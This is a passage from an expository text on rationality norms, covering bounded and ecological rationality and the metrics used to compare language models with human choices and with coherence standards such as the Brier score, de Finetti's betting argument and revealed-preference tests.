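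No one's score on an admissions test affects whether the conjunction rule is true. The argument from betting losses and the table of coin flips in the previous section are better evidence for a norm because a reader can check each step.

### Should research on thinking drop norms?

Elqayam and Evans (2011), in *Subtracting "Ought" from "Is"*, argue that both sides make the same mistake. Evidence about what people do can help us choose between descriptions of how they think, but we can't use it to decide which of two norms is correct.

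Their main example is the card puzzle about vowels and even numbers. Under classical logic, the correct choice is to turn over A and 7, because only those cards could reveal a vowel paired with an odd number, but most people choose A and 4. Oaksford and Chater argued that choosing A and 4 is a sensible way to look for informative evidence, so probability theory is the right norm. Stanovich and West pointed to the more able minority who choose A and 7, and concluded that logic is the right norm. Both pairs of researchers have facts about people, but each also needs a premise about which people to follow, and no experiment on card choices can supply it.

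Other tasks have no standard answer. In one type of puzzle, an island has only knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. An islander says, "I am a knave, and snow is black." In ordinary logic, the false second half makes the whole statement false, so the speaker is a knave. Most participants say there is no way to tell which the speaker is. The first half would be a paradox on its own, and logicians have devised many systems for handling paradoxes. Elqayam and Evans see little reason to prefer one of these systems to the rest.

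Some researchers recommend that psychologists study how people think without judging it against norms, as linguists do with language. Schoolteachers correct "I don't know nothing", but a linguist describing African American Vernacular English records the double negative as part of its grammar.

They also think that scoring answers as right or wrong hides what people are doing. Suppose a test has two valid inferences and two invalid ones, and participants get a point for each one they classify correctly. Someone who accepts all four and someone who rejects all four both score two, even though they gave opposite answers to every question. The same thing can happen with two AI models, so it is worth reporting which answers they gave as well as how many were correct.

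Several replies argue that research can't do entirely without norms. *Just the facts, and only the facts, about human rationality?* (2011), a commentary on the article, objects that reasoning is a competence and that competence is a normative concept. On this view, we can't say that someone is able to multiply without some idea of what correct multiplication is. Elqayam and Evans use "competence" in the linguist's sense, for the knowledge behind a person's behavior, whether or not that knowledge is any good. This works well for language, because a community's usage largely settles its grammar, but less well for reasoning, because a whole community could be wrong about the chance that a cab was blue.

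In another commentary, Achourioti, Fugard and Stenning distinguish rules that define an activity from rules that regulate it. The rules of chess define the game, so someone who ignores them isn't playing chess, whereas a speed limit only regulates driving. They argue that reasoning has defining rules too. A person reading a set of premises might be checking whether a conclusion holds in every possible case, or working out the one situation the writer probably had in mind. These activities have different logics, so a researcher can't interpret a participant's answer without knowing which one the participant was doing.

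Nickerson (2011), in *Norms, Goals, and the Study of Thinking*, similarly argues that norms help us investigate thinking as well as improve it. In a collection that Elqayam and Over (2016) introduce in *From Is to Ought*, Hahn says that norms have explanatory power that purely descriptive accounts can't match. For example, we could accurately list which buttons on a calculator light up which segments, but we understand the device much better once we know that it is adding.

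Elqayam and Over suggest measuring rationality by whether people achieve their personal goals. This measure may still depend on norms. As Schurz and Hertwig point out, heavy smoking is an effective way to get lung cancer, but it would be odd to call it rational for that reason. When we call a means rational, we usually assume the end is worth having.

Elqayam and Evans seem right that a survey of human answers can't establish a norm by itself. But their proposal concerns basic research, and they make an exception for research meant to improve how people think. A psychologist can study why gamblers keep playing without saying what they ought to do, but a therapist who teaches them the laws of probability needs those laws to be correct. Anyone deciding whether an AI system is fit to advise doctors likewise needs a correct standard to judge it by.

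### Norms that allow for limits

Evans later accepted that departures from a norm can be errors, but argued that they are evidence of limited capacity rather than irrationality. This raises the question of whether a norm should account for what a reasoner can do.

The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon thought that theories of choice should take human limits into account. In the 1950s he introduced the term "bounded rationality" for the kind of rational behavior that is possible with the information and computing power that people and other organisms actually have. One of his examples was chess. A player could in principle choose the best move by working through every possible continuation, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that would mean evaluating more positions than there are molecules in the universe.

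Simon proposed that people often *satisfice*, meaning they decide what is good enough and take the first option that meets that standard. A driver who wants to park within five minutes' walk of the theater takes the first such space. There may be a better one around the corner, but looking takes time, and someone else may take the first space meanwhile.

The statistician Leonard Savage gave an example in which standard theory is too demanding. Suppose you must bet on a remote digit of π. The definition of π determines the digit, so a perfectly coherent person would be certain of it. To meet that standard, you would have to calculate the digit, even if the prize weren't worth the effort.

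In this example, your limits affect whether it is sensible to work out the digit, but not which digit is correct. Guessing 7 can be reasonable even if 7 is wrong. It helps to score the answer and the procedure separately, because a normative standard for answers can stay fixed while a standard for procedures depends on who has to carry them out.

Resource rationality makes the second kind of standard precise. Researchers such as Lieder and Griffiths judge a procedure by the value of its results minus the cost of running it. If *h* is a procedure that the reasoner could use, the best one is the one that maximizes

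E[U(*h*)] − C(*h*)

Here E[U(*h*)] is the expected utility of the decision the procedure leads to, and C(*h*) is the utility lost to the time, effort and computing it uses.

Suppose a household can choose from 40 electricity tariffs. Checking all of them would save an expected $100 over the year, while checking only three would save an expected $70. A person takes three minutes to check a tariff and values their time at $20 an hour, so each check costs them $1. A computer can do each check for 1 cent.

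| Procedure | Expected saving | Net gain for the person | Net gain with the computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check all 40 tariffs | $100 | $100 − $40 = **$60** | $100 − $0.40 = **$99.60** |
| Check three tariffs | $70 | $70 − $3 = **$67** | $70 − $0.03 = **$69.97** |

The person should take the shortcut, and the computer should check every tariff. Checking the other 37 tariffs brings in an extra $30, so it is worthwhile for anyone who can do it for less than about 81 cents each. The formula is the same in both columns, but the results differ because the costs are different.

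This approach has two difficulties. Choosing a procedure also takes effort, and if we add that effort to the formula, we then need a procedure for choosing the procedure. A more practical problem is that researchers can make almost any behavior look optimal by assuming a suitable mental burden. If people check only two tariffs, for example, researchers can assume that they find tariffs very boring. Such a defense is convincing only if somebody has measured the burden separately. This is often easier for computers, because somebody is billed for the computation.

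### Shortcuts that fit their surroundings

Besides saving time and effort, some shortcuts give better answers than more elaborate methods, at least in the right environment. The encyclopedia compares them to the ways birds feed. Where many insects are on plants and few are flying, a bird does better by picking them off leaves than by catching them in the air. Gigerenzer and others call a strategy *ecologically rational* if it suits the environment in which someone uses it, so on their view no strategy is rational or irrational in itself.

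In a 1979 example, the psychologist Robyn Dawes predicted whether couples would say they were happily married by subtracting how often they argued from how often they had sex. Of 30 happy couples, only two argued more often than they had sex, while all 12 unhappy couples did. A statistician could instead estimate the best weight for each factor, but with only a few dozen couples, those weights would depend heavily on who happened to be in the sample and might predict less accurately than simple subtraction for the next group.

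This is an example of the *bias-variance trade-off*. A simple rule may be wrong in a consistent way (bias), while a flexible one may change too much between samples (variance). When data are scarce, accepting some bias can reduce total error. In later studies by Gigerenzer's group, simply counting the factors for and against predicted new cases better than standard regression when samples were small.

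### Which defenses carry over to a machine?

The tariff example suggests that before we excuse a machine's shortcut because it is reasonable for people, we need to know what makes it reasonable for them.

If a shortcut is excused in humans because they lack time or memory, it is excused in a machine only if the machine has a similar shortage. A doctor in a hurry may judge how common a disease is by the cases that come to mind. A program that can search the hospital's full records in a second doesn't have that reason to rely on a few memorable patients. Even forgetting is arguably useful to humans, because it leaves the memories we are most likely to need easier to reach. But that argument depends on how much work it takes to search a memory, which is quite different for a database.

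If a shortcut is reasonable for people because it suits their environment, the same reason applies to a machine only if it works in a similar environment. People who judge a restaurant by how many customers it has may choose well in a town where most customers are locals. But a program that recommends restaurants to millions of people could fill a restaurant itself, and the size of the crowd would then be weak evidence about the food.

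Other defenses also apply to machines because they don't depend on human limits. Dawes's rule works when there is little data, and a faster computer doesn't provide more data. A machine with the same 42 couples has the same reason to keep its model simple. If it has records of a million couples, it can probably estimate the weights instead.

The arguments about language also apply to machines. If "probable" can reasonably mean "plausible" in the Linda problem, a model may read it that way just as a person may. The hot hand correction applies to everyone, since it concerns what the data show. According to these defenses, the human answer was right, or correctly answered a different question. The defenses that don't apply to machines are mostly those based on why a person couldn't reasonably have avoided an admitted error.

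### But machines have limits too

Computers are not the perfect reasoners of economic theory either. No machine can examine every continuation in chess. Engineers also satisfice. For example, they may make a classifier as accurate as possible while requiring only that its running time and rate of false alarms stay below acceptable levels. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and longer reasoning costs money and keeps the user waiting.

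Models also adapt to their surroundings, which include their training data. GPT-4's tendency to count 30 letters more reliably than 29 looks like a weak form of ecological rationality. Leaning toward the number that people write more often makes sense when a number in a document is hard to read, but not when all the letters are there to be counted. A habit that suits text prediction causes errors when the model counts, and a defender of ecological rationality would criticize a person for misapplying a habit in the same way.

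A machine can have an excuse, but it has to come from the machine's own situation. Suppose a model gives 80% as its answer to the taxi problem because so many people in its training data reason that way. Those people may never have learned Bayes' rule, or may have had no paper to work on. Dividing 0.12 by 0.29 takes the model very little computation, so the difficulties that make the human error understandable don't excuse the model's.

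The model may still fail to notice that it should do the division, which is a real limit. But developers have some control over such limits. They can let a model reason for longer or give it a calculator, whereas nobody can enlarge a tired doctor's working memory. If a developer decides against these measures because of the expense, the formula should include both that expense and the harm that the resulting errors do to users.

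Copying a human shortcut can also go wrong because people use it with knowledge that the machine lacks. Dawes stressed that somebody has to decide which factors matter before a simple rule can add them up. Similarly, a teenager learning to drive already knows from everyday life that a car can't pass through a utility pole. "Keep to the middle of your lane" is good advice for that teenager, but a system without that knowledge would also need to be told about the pole.

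## How is a match to human responses measured?

We need to measure how closely a model's answers resemble people's before we can say that it has copied a human shortcut. Researchers use several scores for this, and how models rank can depend on which score is used.

### One question, three models

Suppose 70% of people answer A to a question and 30% answer B. One model always answers A, another answers A 70% of the time, and a third answers A half the time.

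| | Always A | A 70% of the time | Coin flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agreement with the majority answer** | 100% | 70% | 50% |
| **Expected agreement with a random person** | 70% | 58% | 50% |
| **Total variation distance** (lower is better) | 0.3 | 0 | 0.2 |
| **Log loss in nats** (lower is better) | infinite | 0.611 | 0.693 |

Of the three models, the one that always answers A scores best on both kinds of agreement and worst on both distance and log loss.

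If a model answers A with probability *q*, its expected agreement with a randomly chosen person is

0.7*q* + 0.3(1 − *q*) = 0.3 + 0.4*q*

A model's agreement with individual people rises with the probability *q* that it gives the majority answer, so it agrees most often by always giving that answer. If 70% of people answer A and 30% answer B, a model that copies this split agrees less often, because it sometimes answers B when the person said A.

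Agreement is a sensible measure if we want the best single guess about the next person, but it can hide a model's failure to reproduce disagreement among people. In *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings*, Pilli and Nallur (2026) gave 1,648 people classic decision problems through a chatbot and had models predict their choices. They point out that a model could raise its accuracy by picking the biased option every time, which would exaggerate how common the bias is, so they also checked whether the models reproduced the size of each bias across the group.

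Total variation distance compares the two sets of shares directly:

TV = ½ Σ |*p*(*x*) − *q*(*x*)|

Here *p*(*x*) is the share of people who give answer *x*, and *q*(*x*) is the model's share. For the model that always answers A, the formula gives ½(0.3 + 0.3) = 0.3, so 30% of its answers would have to change to match the human split.

This distance treats all wrong answers as equally wrong, which doesn't suit rating scales. If everyone answers "agree", a model that always answers "strongly agree" and one that always answers "strongly disagree" both have a distance of 1. The earth mover's distance instead counts how many steps along the scale the model's answers have to move to match the human ones. On a five-point scale, that is one step for "strongly agree" and three for "strongly disagree".

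Neither distance depends on who gave which answer. Suppose a model simulates 100 particular people and gets the 70/30 split exactly right, but assigns all 30 of its B answers to people who said A. Both distances are then zero, even though the model is wrong about 60 of the 100 people.

Log loss scores the probability that the model gave to each person's actual answer:

log loss = −(1/*T*) Σ ln *q*ₜ(answer*ₜ*)

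*T* is the number of responses, and *q*ₜ(answer*ₜ*) is the probability the model gave to response number *t*. For the model that matches the split, the expected loss is −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.3 ln 0.3) = 0.611 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. The model that always answers A gives B a probability of zero, so a single person who answers B makes its loss infinite. Even if it gave A 99%, its expected loss would be 1.39, twice that of the coin flip.

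Expected log loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the true shares of people choosing each option, so overstating the majority's share doesn't improve a model's score. Log loss also works when no two people face the same decision, as in a long game where every player has a different history. We can't compare shares in that case, but we can still check what probability the model gave to each move a player made.

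A language model spreads its probability over its whole vocabulary, including words that aren't valid answers, so it could get a bad score just because it favored a different answer format. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, handle this by dividing the probability of "accept" by the total for all the valid answers. They also exclude comparisons in which either model puts less than 80% of its probability on valid answers.

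### Correlation across questions

With many questions, researchers often correlate the share of people who choose A on each question, *pᵢ*, with the model's probability of choosing A, *qᵢ*:

*r* = Σ(*pᵢ* − *p̄*)(*qᵢ* − *q̄*) / √[Σ(*pᵢ* − *p̄*)² × Σ(*qᵢ* − *q̄*)²]

The bars denote averages over all the questions. The correlation is high if the model's figures rise and fall with people's, even if they are much higher or lower. Suppose 60%, 70% and 80% of people choose A on three questions, and a model chooses A 10%, 20% and 30% of the time. The correlation is a perfect 1, although most people choose A on every question and the model usually chooses B.

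In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues simulated 1,052 Americans and ran five social science experiments on both the people and their simulations. In the current version of the study, the effect sizes in the two groups have a correlation of 0.92, so the simulations predict well which effects are larger, but they overestimate the size of the effects by a median factor of 4.9.

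Correlations also depend on whether the human data are individual decisions or the share of a group that said yes. Suppose people say yes 70% of the time on half of the questions and 30% of the time on the other half, and a model predicts these percentages exactly. Its correlation with individual decisions is only 0.4, because each person says either yes or no. Its correlation with group shares is about 0.92 for groups of 30 people and close to 1 for very large groups.

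Shapira and colleagues use individual decisions for games with several rounds and group shares for lotteries, with 28 to 31 people answering each lottery. This is fine for their purposes because they compare two models on the same data, but a higher correlation on the lotteries than on the games would not show that a model understands lotteries better.

### The noise ceiling

People don't always give the same answer twice, so nobody should expect a model to match every answer from one session. The noise ceiling is the best score that this inconsistency allows, and researchers usually estimate it by asking people the same questions again.

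Park and colleagues had an AI interviewer talk to each participant for two hours about their life and opinions. The participants then answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans' attitudes, and answered them again two weeks later. For each participant, a language model read the interview transcript and answered the survey as that person.

In the 2024 version, the simulations matched 68.85% of people's original survey answers, and people matched 81.25% of their own. The researchers divided one by the other:

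normalized accuracy = 68.85 / 81.25 ≈ 0.85

This is where the study's well-known 85% figure comes from. It does not mean that the simulations got 85% of the answers right.

The current version uses Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and its best simulations also draw on each person's answers to other survey questions. They match 72.8% of answers, compared with 79.5% for the people themselves. The main text now reports these figures side by side and doesn't divide them. Dividing gives 0.92, which sounds excellent, but simply giving the most common answer to every question scores 59.3%, and dividing that by 79.5% gives 0.75. To see what the simulations add, we can subtract the 59.3% first:

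(72.8 − 59.3) / (79.5 − 59.3) = 13.5 / 20.2 ≈ 0.67

So knowing about the individual gets the model about two-thirds of the way from the most common answer to people's own consistency.

A model can, however, predict people's answers more accurately than people repeat them. Suppose each person has a favorite answer to a two-option question and gives it 90% of the time. Their answers in two sessions will agree 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time, but a model that knew everyone's favorite would be right 90% of the time, for a normalized accuracy of 1.10.

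The time between sessions matters too. On 108 of 131 survey questions, participants were more consistent over two weeks than earlier research had found people to be over two years. A longer gap would therefore probably lower the ceiling and raise the normalized score, even if the simulations didn't change.

Log loss has a different limit. In the 70/30 example, a model that knows only the split has an expected loss of at least 0.611, although a perfect score is zero. For real tasks, we rarely know the true probabilities, so we can rarely calculate this limit. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) examines a learning task that has no right answers, and therefore no human accuracy to match. As the nearest substitute, it uses the log loss of a simple learning model fitted to people's choices. A model that beats this benchmark predicts those choices better than the simple model does, which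 is a weaker result than "human-level" suggests.

### Whose answers are typical?

A human-match score also depends on which humans are in the sample. Suppose 90% of people choose A in one country and 50% do in another country of the same size. Together, the two countries produce the 70/30 split. A model that matches this split has a distance of zero from the combined group but 0.2 from each country.

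Even careful samples overrepresent some groups and underrepresent others. Park and colleagues set quotas based on the US census, but only 2.3% of their participants had not finished high school, against a target of 10.6%. Democrats made up 35.3%, compared with a target of 27.0%. Everyone took part in English. Many psychology experiments draw on a much narrower group, mostly people from rich Western countries.

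A larger and more varied pool helps, but we still need to choose the right people from it. Predicting how Brazilian retirees will respond to a new tax form requires data from Brazilian retirees, and adding a thousand American students to the sample would probably make the prediction worse.

Averages are similarly misleading within a single group. If half of the respondents rate a policy 1 out of 5 and half rate it 5, the average is 3, which nobody chose. Simulated answers tend to cluster closer to the average than real ones do. When Park and colleagues gave the model only demographic facts about each person, the standard deviation of the simulated answers was about 70% of the real one. With interviews and survey answers, the figure rose to 87%.

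The simulations based on demographics also matched the person's answers only 61% of the time, but matched those of a simulation given no information about the person 75% of the time. Adding interviews and survey answers raised the match with the person to 73% and lowered the match with the other simulation to 64%.

A low error can hide the same problem. The researchers also fine-tuned a smaller model on participants' own responses and tested it on economic games, such as dividing money with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, its average error was 0.24, lower than the 0.28 from predicting the average choice for everyone. But it achieved this by predicting the same answer for nearly everyone. Anyone who used that model to study generosity would find almost no difference between generous and selfish people.

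Disagreement among people may be noise or information, and we can't tell which from a single survey. In the 70/30 example, people could form two groups with firm opinions, and everyone would repeat their answer on a retest. Or everyone could be unsure and answer A 70% of the time, and only 58% would repeat their answer. In the first case, an answer key that keeps only A leaves out the settled view of 30% of the population. In the second, no fact about a person would help predict their answer, but it would still be useful to know that people are unsure.

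Failing to predict a difference between people doesn't prove it is noise. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, told models facts such as a participant's age, nationality and education, and found that this barely improved predictions of that person's choices in psychology experiments. But the models could already see the person's earlier choices in the same experiment, which may well predict the next one better than the person's age does.

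Some groups are also easier to predict because their members are more consistent. In the survey, the best simulations were 5.2 percentage points more accurate for the best-predicted political group than for the worst-predicted one, and people's own consistency differed by the same amount. A gap in raw accuracy therefore doesn't by itself show that a model is worse at simulating one group.

### What does a high match prove?

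*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) describes Centaur, a language model built to match human choices. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, on transcripts of 160 psychology experiments with about 60,000 participants and more than 10 million choices. They used data from 90% of the participants for training and data from the rest for testing.

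Centaur's log loss averaged 0.44, compared with 0.58 for Llama and 0.56 for models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks. Since e^(−0.44) ≈ 0.64, Centaur typically assigned about 64% probability to the choice a person actually made, while Llama assigned 56% and the specialized models 57%. Centaur beat the specialized models in all but one experiment, but it still left a lot of human behavior unpredicted.

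Centaur also had a lower loss than Llama on tasks outside its training data. In one learning task, the researchers replaced a story about spaceships with one about magic carpets, and Centaur's loss was 0.51 while Llama's was 0.63. On logical reasoning problems, a type they had deliberately left out of training, Centaur's loss was 1.65 and Llama's was 1.92.

The larger Psych-201 study by Binz and colleagues mainly found that ordinary post-training makes models less like people, but it also tested Centaur on further new tasks. Centaur's average gain was *d* = 0.28 (standard error 0.10). Cohen's *d* is a difference divided by the standard deviation, and researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. So some of what Centaur learned carries over to new tasks, but the effect is modest.

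Some of Centaur's success comes from picking up patterns in a person's earlier answers. With those answers, it exceeded the noise ceiling in two experiments for which its developers had estimated one. When it had to predict each answer without the earlier ones, it did about as well as the specialized models and got roughly halfway to the ceiling.

*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) explains that a model can predict a person's choices almost perfectly without behaving like them when it plays by itself. Suppose someone plays one slot machine for 55 rounds, notices that it has stopped paying, and plays another for the remaining 45. A model that always predicts "the same as last time" is right in 98 of the 99 rounds after the first. But if that model plays by itself, it repeats its own last choice every round, so it never changes machines.

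They tested Centaur on a game like this, in which the better machine became the worse one halfway through. Centaur predicted choices better than Llama did, but when it played by itself, it adapted less, and in some runs it never switched machines. The choices it had to predict came from a simple learning program rather than people, so the result is only indirect evidence about human behavior.

The critics' next test used human data from the "horizon task", in which people choose between two machines and explore more when they have more rounds left. Centaur predicted people's choices about as well as a specialized model did, but failed to show this pattern when it played by itself. Centaur's developers had run it on the same task and reported a success, because its average reward was close to people's (54.1 against 52.8) and an overall estimate suggested that it explored to a similar degree.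 The critics instead measured how often Centaur made the best choice as the rounds went by. A model can evidently match people on one summary of a task and still miss the effect that the task was designed to show.

Another criticism is that Centaur's predictions may not depend much on the task. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, removed the instructions from four tasks or replaced them with an instruction to always choose "J". Centaur still predicted people's responses better than the specialized models on all four. When they left only the list of keys each person had pressed, it still did better on two.

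Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on superficial statistical patterns and doesn't truly understand instructions. The results from the bare lists of keys support the claim about patterns. The "J" test is less convincing, because the transcript clearly showed that the person wasn't pressing J every time, so a good predictor should have ignored the instruction. Centaur also did better with the original instructions than with any altered version, so it makes some use of them.

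The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues instead tested whether Centaur has human limits. According to O'Grady's *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind* (2025), they found that it could recall up to 256 digits, while people usually manage about seven, and that it would give reaction times of 1 millisecond when prompted to. These are strong counterexamples to the idea that Centaur works like a human mind, because a limited memory affects almost everything people do. They matter less to someone who only wants to predict choices in tasks similar to those in Centaur's training data.

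Bowers and colleagues (2025), in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, also argue that predicting behavior is not the same as explaining it. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) similarly calls Centaur a step toward a model of behavior without cognition, because it proposes no mechanism for how people think. The developers did find that Centaur's internal activity predicted brain scans better than Llama's did. But when they used scans of people reading sentences, the correlation improved by only 0.007, which is very weak evidence of a shared process.

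A model can predict an outcome without reproducing the process that produces it. As Namazova and colleagues note, AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins without simulating how they fold. But if a model shared the process behind human responses, we would have a reason to expect the match to continue when the task changes. Otherwise, we have to test the match on each new kind of task.

Centaur can also help researchers find an explanation, even if it doesn't contain one. Binz and colleagues studied how people choose between two products that four experts have rated. They started with a rule generated by another AI model, in which people pick the product with more positive ratings and use the best expert to break ties. This rule scored 181.7 on a measure of fit where lower is better, and Centaur scored 72.5. The researchers then looked at the choices that Centaur predicted well and the rule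 did not. In these cases, people had chosen the product with fewer positive ratings because a better expert liked it. A revised rule, short enough to write on one line, weighs the number of positive ratings against the quality of the experts. It scored 71.7, about the same as Centaur.

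## How can a model be scored against a norm?

Scoring a model against a norm requires some way to show that an answer is wrong, but not a sample of people, which a human-match score needs. We can check the model's answers against the facts (correspondence) or against one another (coherence). *Theories of truth as assessment criteria in judgment and decision making* (Dunwoody, 2009) describes the psychologist Kenneth Hammond's claim that how competent people seem depends on which of these tests a researcher chooses. How competent a model seems also depends on that choice, because a model can do well on one test and badly on the other.

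### Accuracy and calibration

If the questions have known answers, we can count how many the model gets right. But its accuracy depends on which questions it attempts. Schurz and Hertwig measure the success of a way of reasoning by how often it works where it applies and by how many situations it applies to. A model that attempts only 20 of 100 legal questions and gets 19 right is 95% accurate, but one that attempts them all and gets 80 right may help more people. Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does compared with no answer.

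Forecasts need a finer score, because a model that gives a 70% chance of rain isn't simply wrong if the day stays dry. The usual choice is the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome:

Brier score = (1/*N*) Σ (*fᵢ* − *oᵢ*)²

Here *N* is the number of forecasts, *fᵢ* is the probability the model gave, and *oᵢ* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is zero, and a model that always forecasts 50% scores 0.25.

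Suppose it rains on three days out of ten. One model gives a 30% chance of rain every day, and another says 80% on the three wet days and 10% on the seven dry ones. The first is perfectly calibrated, because it rained on 30% of the days for which it said 30%. The second isn't, because it rained on every day for which it said 80%. But only the second helps anyone decide when to take an umbrella, and the Brier score reflects this:

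- Always 30%: 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21
- 80% or 10%: 0.3 × 0.2² + 0.7 × 0.1² = 0.019

The Brier score also doesn't reward exaggeration. If the true chance of rain is 70%, a model that says 70% has an expected score of 0.21, while one that rounds up to 100% has an expected score of 0.30. Log loss, which the previous section applied to human choices, has the same property when we apply it to outcomes.

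Evaluators can compute these scores only once they know what happened, so they can't score a forecast about 2028 until then. They can ask about past events instead, but the model may have read about those during training. For some questions, such as those about a new kind of pandemic, there may also be no similar past events.

### Probabilities that fit together

Coherence tests don't require data on outcomes. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) bases them on representation theorems, which state that behavior obeys certain rules *if and only if* some well-defined beliefs or goals could account for it. The "if and only if" makes the test complete, so if a model's answers pass, no further test of the same answers could show that they are incoherent in that sense.

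Bruno de Finetti proved the theorem for probabilities. As the bets about Linda showed, someone who accepts bets at incoherent probabilities can face a certain loss. De Finetti showed that the converse also holds, so nobody can guarantee that a bettor will lose if the bettor's probabilities all fit into a single assignment that obeys the laws of probability.

Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.6 that a bill will pass and 0.5 that it won't. A fair price is then 0.60 for a ticket that pays 1 if the bill passes, and 0.50 for one that pays 1 if it doesn't. A bettor sells the model half a ticket of each kind and collects 0.30 + 0.25 = 0.55. Exactly one of the half-tickets will pay out, so the bettor owes 0.50 and gains 0.05 whatever happens.

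Andrews uses the largest gain that a bettor can guarantee as a score for incoherence:

*L*(*p*) = max over *b* of min over *ω* of Σ *bᵢ*(1*ᵢ*(*ω*) − *pᵢ*), where Σ |*bᵢ*| ≤ 1

In this formula, *pᵢ* is the model's probability for event *i*, and *bᵢ* is the bettor's stake on it, which is negative for a bet against it. The term 1*ᵢ*(*ω*) is 1 if event *i* happens in outcome *ω* and 0 otherwise. The limit on total stakes stops the bettor from increasing the gain just by betting more. In the example, both stakes are −0.5 and *L* is 0.05. Someone who gives Linda a 30% chance of being a feminist bank teller and a 20% chance of being a bank teller also scores 0.05, so the formula measures different kinds of incoherence on the same scale.

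Incoherence also makes the model's probabilities less accurate, as James Joyce's theorem implies. If the model changed its probabilities from 0.6 and 0.5 to 0.55 and 0.45, its average Brier score would improve by only 0.0025, from 0.205 to 0.2025 if the bill passed and from 0.305 to 0.3025 if it didn't.

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) used this idea in a large test. They took questions from forecasting websites and news articles, generated logically related ones, and asked the models each question separately. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, three sizes of Llama 3.1, o1-mini and o1-preview on ten rules, with 500 sets of questions per rule for most models.

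Their main score also measures a trader's guaranteed profit, but in a market that penalizes errors near 0 or 1 more heavily. Forecasts of 0.6 and 0.5 for an event and its negation score about 0.01, while 0.89 and 0.01 score about 0.06, although both sums are 0.1 away from 1. A model fails a check if its score is at least 0.01. The table gives results for four of the ten rules, with website questions before the slash and news questions after it. The last column shows how closely inconsistency tracked the Brier score across the models and prompting methods.

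| Rule | Failures by o1-mini | Correlation with Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its negation add up to 1 | 58% / 52% | 0.60 / −0.36 |
| Two wordings of a question get the same answer | 56% / 53% | 0.57 / 0.13 |
| If *P* implies *Q*, then *P* is no more likely than *Q* | 27% / 18% | 0.51 / 0.21 |
| *P*'s chance times the chance of *Q* given *P* equals the chance of both | 41% / 66% | 0.92 / 0.71 |

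These failure rates are high for what was then one of the best reasoning models. Some of the failures may be small, though, because a gap of about four percentage points is enough to fail near 0 or 1.

The correlations suggest that coherence can help identify accurate forecasters before the outcomes are known. But better models tend to do better at everything. Across all ten rules, the correlations were 0.62 and 0.49, only a little higher than the 0.55 and 0.38 that the researchers got from error rates on a general knowledge test. The rule about conditional probability correlated much more strongly, but it was the best of ten, so its advantage may shrink on new questions.

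Paleka and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o-mini's forecasts so that related answers fit together better. This reduced violations of the rules used for the adjustment, but it didn't reliably reduce violations of other rules or improve accuracy, as measured by the Brier score. The example of the bill suggests one reason accuracy didn't reliably improve, since removing a 10-point inconsistency barely changed the score. Training for accuracy may work better. Andrews cites a 2025 study by Chandak and colleagues in which training a model on the outcomes of its forecasts also made it more consistent, although they hadn't trained it for consistency.

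Newer models rarely break the conjunction rule, the best-known rule of the group. On 50 English items in *OptimismBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini Flash 3 never broke it, while Claude Haiku 4.5 broke it 5% of the time and Mistral Large 10%. But in 28% to 33% of cases, the five models violated a less famous rule, that a probability should move in only one direction as some quantity in the question increases. Training data contain many discussions of the Linda problem, the classic test of the conjunction rule, so a test that covers only famous fallacies will probably make a model look more coherent than it is.

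A failure also doesn't prove that a model can't reason coherently. Ku and colleagues report that GPT-4's probabilities for "A", "B", "A and B" and "A or B" were systematically inconsistent with one another, but they warn that the wording of a question or the method of testing can hide a model's ability. An evaluator can check this by asking the same questions in several ways. Andrews would still count disagreement between wordings as incoherence if the model's role stays the same. If we tell it to answer as an optimist and then as a pessimist, we should expect different forecasts.

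### Choices that fit together

Afriat's theorem offers a similar test for purchases. Suppose a model shops for a household. In the first week, apples cost $1 and loaves of bread cost $2, and it buys 2 apples and 4 loaves for $10. It could have bought 4 apples and 2 loaves for $8, so its choice reveals a preference for the bundle with more bread. In the second week, apples cost $2 and loaves cost $1, and it buys 4 apples and 2 loaves for $10. The bundle with more bread would now have cost $8, so this choice reveals the opposite preference.

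These choices violate the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP). Under GARP, if your choices show, directly or through a chain of comparisons, that you like bundle A at least as much as bundle B, then A must not have been cheaper than B when you bought B. Afriat proved that a set of choices satisfies GARP if and only if the choices maximize some utility function that is continuous, rises with the amount of each good, and is concave (has no increasing returns).

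The critical cost efficiency index, or CCEI, measures how serious a violation is. We choose a fraction *e* and say that a buyer prefers the chosen bundle to another only if the other cost no more than *e* times what the buyer spent. The CCEI is the largest *e* at which no contradictions remain. In the example, the household spent $10 each time, and each bundle it rejected cost $8. The contradiction remains for any *e* above 0.8, so the CCEI is 0.8. Roughly, the household could have done as well by its own standards with 20% less money.

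A CCEI of 1 usually means that the choices are consistent, but they can still violate GARP if a rejected bundle cost exactly as much as the chosen one. Andrews shows that drawing prices at random makes such ties extremely unlikely, as long as the model spends its whole budget. However, a model can get a perfect score by following a simple rule, such as always spending half its money on each good.

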